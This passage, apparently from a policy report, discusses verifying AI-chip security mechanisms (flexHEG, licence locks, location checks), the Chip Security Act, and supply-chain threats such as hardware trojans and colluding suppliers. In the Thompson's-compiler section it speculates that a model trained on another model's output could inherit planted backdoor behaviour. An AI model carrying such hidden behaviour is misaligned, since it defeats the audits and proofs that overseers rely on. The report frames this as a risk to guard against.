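In Petrie and Aarne's strongest version, the "interlock" design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path and can examine the data itself. If it had to rely on figures from the accelerator instead, its conclusions would be only as reliable as the accelerator. One way to build an interlock is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines. Petrie and Aarne think companies other than the chipmaker may be able to do this.

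### How much logic is left to verify

Petrie and Aarne state that the interlock removes the need to trust the accelerator's internal operation. An assertion's cone of influence, the logic that could affect whether it holds, can be used to estimate how much verification this saves. If an accelerator counts its own operations, the cone for the assertion "the reported total is right" could include much of the accelerator. With an interlock, the cone shrinks to the guarantee processor, its connection to the data path, the encryption hardware and the clock, so errors in the accelerator can't make the report false.

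This holds only if all the relevant data passes through the interlock, which depends on the physical layout and the enclosure as well as the RTL. The guarantee processor must also infer from the data what the accelerator computed. Petrie and Aarne list accurately recording a workload's computations as a project still to be done. A mistake in the inference method would produce false reports even if the hardware had no errors.

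Where the designers put the guarantee processor also affects how much an outsider can check. Building it into the accelerator's main chip gives the best security and access to data, but Petrie and Aarne warn that outsiders would have trouble auditing functions spread throughout the chip. They suggest keeping these functions in dedicated blocks whose designs the manufacturer could publish. New firmware for existing chips would be much quicker to deploy, but auditors might find it harder to confirm that it works as intended on a proprietary chip.

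How well AI-written verification would work on such a system has to be inferred from related evidence. Current formal tools may be able to handle a small processor, as they could two of Su and colleagues' three RISC-V cores. In *HierSVA*, generated assertions covered much less of the modules that mostly connect other modules than of the simplest modules. Such assertions might therefore cover the guarantee processor's own parts well but cover much less of its connection to the accelerator, on which the whole interlock depends.

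*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes OpenTitan as a promising example of open security hardware that a flexHEG design might use directly. Yet OpenTitan's own tests passed a random number generator that could no longer raise its fatal alert. A guarantee processor would need good random numbers for its encryption keys, and a generator that failed without an alert could undermine every report the processor signs. OpenTitan's design is public and has an extensive regression test suite, so publication alone doesn't close gaps like this.

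Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. For the version built into the accelerator, they estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. Anyone trying to shorten this schedule will be tempted to have language models write the checks and to accept the first set that passes.

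### Verification that rival states can accept

A company that uses AI to verify its own chip mainly has to convince itself and its customers. An international agreement on AI requires more, because each state has to believe that the chips in its rival's data centres report accurately and that the chips in its own data centres contain no hidden controls.

Saying "our model checked it" would settle neither point. The other side doesn't know how the model was trained or what it was shown, and has reason to suspect that the model's owner would hide an awkward result. A second model from the same country would hardly help. This too is an inference, based on the ordinary problem of relying on a rival's word.

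A state can, however, give its rival proofs, tests and assumptions to check. The rival can run the proofs through its own tools, regardless of who wrote the proofs. It can also insert its own faults to see whether the tests catch them, and have its own engineers review the assumptions. Each side still has to read the specification for itself and decide whether the proved assertions cover it.

Aarne and Petrie expect firmware, software and the guarantee processor's logic to be particularly suitable for checking after someone else has designed them, and physical defences much less so. Confirming that a manufactured chip matches the design both sides checked is a separate problem.

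Rivals may also distrust the specification. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, the DES cipher and the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator. If a chip's RTL followed a weakened standard exactly, formal verification against that standard would confirm the match without revealing the weakness.

One remedy is an international review in which the designers justify every choice. Another is to design the parts jointly from the start, so that a choice without a good reason stands out. Aarne and Petrie think a new joint design is particularly important for the enclosure. If a language model wrote part of the design, engineers from the other side would have to test each reason, not just read it.

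States that can't work together that closely could use redundant parts. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own security processor from a common specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one bloc used a backdoor in its own processor, the other's processor would expose it, so a third country could trust the device if it believed the blocs wouldn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that overhead might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they think would be bearable. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps made of several layers from different blocs.

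This arrangement would demand a lot of the specification. Suppose it contains the four-cycle rule, and one bloc's processor answers on tick 2 while the other's answers on tick 3. Both obey the rule, but a device that compares them on every tick would lock. Either the specification has to fix the exact timing, or the device has to wait for both answers before comparing them. Redundancy is meant to catch backdoors rather than honest mistakes, so if both blocs' engineers use similar language models, both processors could contain the same error and the comparison would miss it.

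### Whether these functions are backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a system) in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator referred to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. To China, a location tracker that reports to the US government could look much like a backdoor.

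Nvidia publicly took a similar position, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, and that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

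Supporters of flexHEG reply that its functions would not be secret. Petrie and Aarne require that it contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no intentional flaws, and that third parties be able to verify this. They want the design to be open source so that anyone can look for such backdoors and flaws. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden functions, which China's regulator was asking about.

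Publishing the design is a weaker answer to Nvidia's point about hackers. A published licence check can still stop the chip, and an attacker who found an error in it could stop the chip without the regulator's consent. Aarne and Petrie accept that reviewers may miss subtle weaknesses even in an open design. Openness also doesn't decide who issues the licences. A buyer in China could read every line of a lock's RTL, agree that it works as described, and still refuse to buy a chip that a foreign government can turn off. FlexHEG's rule that several parties must approve any change is meant to address this, but it would require agreement on which parties to include.

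We can infer two possible effects of AI-written verification, one supporting each side of this argument. It could make audits cheaper for countries with few chip engineers, which would make openness more valuable. It could also create false confidence if every auditor uses the same few models and they all miss the same flaw.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks in December 2026

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a House version 42 to 0, according to sponsor Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*.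 The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) dates that vote to 26 March 2026 and estimates that the bill would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031.

The bill hasn't become law. In November it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still considering such measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of one advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass. Also on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people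 were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

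On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require a location check of its own. Neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* describes a small program on the customer's servers that collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. The system combines this data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are. It is mainly a software check that reports a location, not a kill switch, so it needn't contradict what Nvidia said in 2025. Because it runs on chips already in use, its reliability depends much more on that software and the chips' existing security features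 than on any new RTL that a language model might help verify.

Even a correct location report has limited value. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and concludes that tracking isn't feasible at scale. CSET is more favourable and expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a significant but feasible price, though it warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. It recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before making any mandatory, and that a certified third party run the servers. A trial period would also be a good time to find design errors, since a false report would do little harm then.

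As drafted, the bill would let companies track chips through inspections, signed statements or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America. Inspections and signed statements need no new circuitry, so companies could comply without relying on AI-written verification. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Before such a law took effect, someone would have to show that the licence check blocks unlicensed chips without ever blocking licensed ones.

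## Trust in the supply chain beyond the design files

The checks described so far all examine files. A proof that a licence lock works is of little use if the chip in the data centre differs from the RTL the proof covers. Many companies handle a design between those two stages. In a talk summarised by SEMI, a chip industry association, Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm listed among them tool vendors, sellers of design blocks, mask shops, factories, packaging and test companies, and distributors. No single company can see the whole chain. According to ACM Queue (2020), one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers.

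### From purchased blocks to a delivered chip

Each stage leaves some evidence, but the customer seldom holds it.

| Stage | Evidence a customer could ask for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | The block's RTL, tests and proofs | The seller, and the chip company if it bought the RTL |
| Design tools | The same check repeated in another vendor's tool | The chip company |
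| Translation into gates | A proof that the netlist behaves like the RTL | The chip company |
| Physical layout | A comparison of the layout with the netlist | The chip company or a layout contractor |
| Manufacture | Production measurements, images of finished chips | The factory, or a laboratory that made the images |
| Testing and packaging | Electrical test results for each chip | The test and packaging company |
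| Delivery | Custody records, a signed identity | The manufacturer and distributors |

A chip company usually begins with design blocks it has developed or bought, as *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains. The company can test a block like any other part of the design if it receives the block's RTL. A netlist alone gives it much less information, because a list of gates doesn't show what the designer intended.

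The evidence is strongest for the translation into gates, because equivalence checking covers every input. The layout is less certain, and chip companies in a hurry sometimes hire a contractor to draw it or to add circuits that help the factory test each chip. These test circuits weren't in the RTL, so proofs about the RTL don't cover them. Engineers normally run the equivalence check with the test circuits switched off, so its result applies only while they stay off.

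HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how the contractor then receives the RTL or netlist and produces the layout, which the factory uses to make its masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meeting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida said there that chips still need verification during layout and after manufacture, regardless of earlier security work.

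The factory is probably the hardest stage to check. Tests after manufacture are mainly designed to find defects such as broken wires, and an inactive trojan doesn't behave like a defect. Designers can try to limit a factory's opportunities to add circuitry. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested the defences of the time on more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs, against four kinds of trojan. Every defence left the chips open to attack, and some didn't work at all. Newer defences may do better. Designers of the most advanced chips can rarely switch to another factory, since TSMC made about 90% of those chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

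A laboratory can compare a finished chip with its layout. IEEE Spectrum's *No trade secret or hardware trojan can hide from ptychographic X-ray laminography* (2022) describes X-ray methods that reconstruct a chip's wiring layer by layer without destroying the chip. The researchers first tried one of these methods on part of an Intel processor. A newer version can resolve 4-nanometre details, according to USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*. The team's earlier work used X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, so few customers could scan chips this way themselves.

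The number of chips to image depends on where a change could have happened. A change to the masks affects every chip made from them, so imaging one chip is enough if the image is good. If someone swaps a few chips during packaging or shipping, most of the delivery is still genuine, so the laboratory has to image a random sample. If 1% of the chips are bad, it needs a sample of 299 for a 95% chance of including a bad one. The laboratory also needs the layout, which the chip company may refuse to share.

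Production data may be more practical. A US Air Force report describes gaining assurance from measurements at every step of design and production. Chip companies and their factories already use this process for quality control, and the US military was exploring it for a chip in GPS receivers. One speaker at the NIST workshop said that the manufacturer GlobalFoundries accumulates about 12 terabytes of data a day. But a customer who distrusts the factory would need a way to confirm its measurements.

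On delivery, a chip can identify itself by signing a message with a secret key stored inside it, a process called attestation. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, notes that current attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, Intel designs the chip, makes it and runs the attestation service for two of its security technologies. A customer who doubts Intel therefore gains little from that service.

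Tiny natural differences between chips can also serve as fingerprints, as a talk reported in SEMI's *Stopping counterfeits with physics* explains. A match shows that the delivered chip is the one measured earlier, which rules out a later swap, but it doesn't show whether the factory followed the design.

### When suppliers cooperate against the customer

Most of these checks assume that one company will expose another's tampering. The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when dishonest people at different stages work together. It divides a chip's life into eight stages and identifies three in which someone could add a trojan: design, integration (where engineers combine their own blocks with purchased ones) and manufacturing.

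They rate the threat at 10 out of 10 if people at all three stages cooperate. Without the manufacturer it falls to 8, and without the designer to 6. They consider the designer more dangerous because a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to reach. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. In their account, cooperation mainly increases the number of trojans, which makes it more likely that one goes unnoticed.

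The scale is a ranking based on judgement, so it doesn't show how much worse an 8 is than a 6. Rekhi and colleagues encourage analysts to build their own scales. Their second example, the theft of a design that its owner has locked with a secret key, shows more clearly why cooperation helps attackers. A manufacturer has experience of many companies' designs, and a user has a working chip to experiment on. Together they are more likely to recover the design than either is alone.

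The trojan scale omits testers, although Rekhi and colleagues call testing a critical stage that must be secure. A factory and a tester who collude may be the worst pair for a customer, because the customer relies on the tester to detect tampering by the factory. Suppose an honest tester would catch 90% of altered chips (an invented figure). A tester colluding with the factory would report none of them, and the customer couldn't tell from the paperwork.

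The white paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but its reasoning suggests they pose a risk. An agent that writes RTL, connects purchased blocks and writes the tests has the access of several stages at once, so whoever controls it could tamper with the chip without conspiring with anyone else.

### Stricter checks for the chips that matter most

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), covers the whole route from design to manufacture. Its threat model concentrates on the attacks with the greatest impact. The researchers find that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection by itself, so they recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest assurance for the chips and processes where a successful attack would do the most harm.

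Neutral third parties would carry out the verification, and companies would share data in ways that protect their secrets. This could give the laboratory the layout it needs. Ilhan and colleagues want the system to work across borders, so that even rival states could use it when they cooperate on AI governance.

Grading would suit a system like flexHEG. The guarantee processor and its connection to the accelerator could go in the top grade and the accelerator in a lower one, because the interlock is meant to work without trust in the accelerator. Ordinary AI chips are harder to grade because the same model can be used to recommend videos or plan military operations, and the manufacturer may not know how a given chip will be used. Either every chip of that model gets the stricter treatment, or someone inspects certain chips again once their use is known, by which time evidence from production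 may be harder to obtain.

These measures also cost money. At NIST's 2024 workshop, according to Rekhi and colleagues, Jeremy Muldavin of a standards committee on the security of physical systems said the market had very little preference for an assured supply. He expected buyers to go back to the cheapest chips unless standards made the assurance measurable. A regulator who wants the top grade for AI chips would probably have to require it.

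### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that nobody could find by reading source code. The attack used a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson first changed the compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he made a second one that added both changes whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He translated the altered source once, then restored the original. From then on, the compiler kept adding the password to the login program and both changes to new versions of itself, even though the source code for both programs was clean.

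A synthesis tool does for RTL what a compiler does for software, so a compromised tool could produce a bad netlist from clean RTL. An equivalence checker would expose the difference, unless it was compromised too. A chip company can reduce this risk by buying the two tools from different vendors, because an attacker would then have to compromise two unrelated tools and make them agree. It can't eliminate the risk, because both tools are programs that a compiler produced, and they run on processors that earlier design tools helped to create, so the company can't check everything from the bottom up.

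AI agents make the problem worse because they are harder to inspect. An expert can read a compromised compiler's instructions one by one, but nobody can read the billions of numbers behind a model's behaviour that way. A new model trained on RTL that an older one wrote might also inherit planted behaviour, a little like Thompson's compiler. This is an inference from Thompson's argument, not a documented attack on a chip.

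### Nvidia's software in the design tools

The three main tool vendors all depend on Nvidia to some degree. Downing describes their agents as largely built on Nvidia's technology. Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) reports that Cadence's agent uses Nvidia's Nemotron language models and relies on Nvidia's OpenShell software for security. Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026) reports that Siemens has added Nvidia's AI technology to its long-running agents. Synopsys says it developed its workflows with Nvidia's technology. Cadence's and Synopsys's checking tools can also run on Nvidia's processors.

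These reports document the dependence, but none describes tampering or a design error that spread through Nvidia's software. The risk is inferred, and the most likely problem is an honest mistake. A chip company that buys agents from two vendors to get independent checks might find that both use the same underlying model, in which case they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Nvidia may also have a conflict of interest. AMD competes with it in AI chips and uses two of Synopsys's agent workflows, so AMD may be relying partly on Nvidia's software to check its designs. Sabotage is unlikely because Nvidia would lose a great deal if it were caught exploiting that position, but the software may still be unsuited to AMD's designs.

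The older tools limit the damage from a flawed model, which can produce weak assertions but not false proofs. A chip company can easily check the engine's results for errors caused by the hardware by repeating a sample of the proofs on another manufacturer's processors. Weak assertions are harder to find, and knowing which model wrote them helps. The vendor's name may not be enough to identify the model, since Downing notes that Synopsys's agents also work alongside customers' own models.

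### Records of origin

A chip company can keep a record of where each file came from. For a test of the four-cycle rule, a useful record would include:

- the model and version that wrote the test, and the documents and code it had access to
- the version of the simulator that ran it
- the person who approved it, and any changes that person made
- a hash of the file, which is a short code calculated from its contents, with a digital signature

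A reviewer could tell from this record whether the test's author had seen the RTL. If engineers later found that one version of a model tended to count delays from the wrong tick, they could find every file that version wrote. Good records would also help with the two most common causes of vulnerabilities in Qualcomm's chips, which O'Loughlin said at the 2024 workshop were, in order, a failure to follow the company's own process and a gap in tracing specifications.

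Existing requirements and products deal mostly with companies and physical parts. According to Siemens' *Security throughout the semiconductor lifecycle*, Section 224 of a US defence law set a January 2023 deadline for military chips to meet supply chain standards, which cover where a chip was made and who owns the company. FedTech's *How government can assure supply chain integrity and speed innovation process* (2026) describes, in promotional terms, how Intel offers customers a verifiable chain of custody and limits manufacture to certain regions.

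In a talk reported in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), AMD's Prabhu Jayanna called for a permanent record of every major manufacturing step, signatures that connect the design files to the finished silicon, and third-party audits.

NIST is working towards shared records too. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report on a January 2026 workshop with cloud companies, carmakers, chipmakers and two of the main tool vendors. One group aimed to get design blocks and design tools to comply with provenance rules in less than a year. Participants were willing to agree on standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary data, and they didn't agree on who should pay. Chips that combine small dies from several vendors make the task harder, because a customer has to judge a whole network of suppliers. NIST planned to start on a prototype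 within months and would probably hold another workshop on it in spring 2027.

Standards alone won't be enough. A participant in the 2024 workshop said there were about 300 related standards, yet Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* calls the use of chip identities and certificates "spotty, at best". Neither Jayanna's proposal nor Lightman and colleagues' list of goals mentions AI models, so a buyer who wants to know which model wrote a file should ask separately.

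Even complete, signed records don't prove that a chip is free of trojans. A cryptographic signature shows that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but it can't reveal a trojan that was already in the RTL. A signed layout also doesn't prove that the factory's masks match it. SEMI's account of Jayanna's talk therefore goes too far in claiming that signatures prevent the insertion of trojans.

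An auditor can't always repeat the work from the record, because vendors retire models and the same prompt can produce different code. The record also can't prove that an engineer read a test, since a signature only shows that someone used the engineer's key to approve it. If the same key approved 400 files in an hour, that is good evidence that nobody read them.
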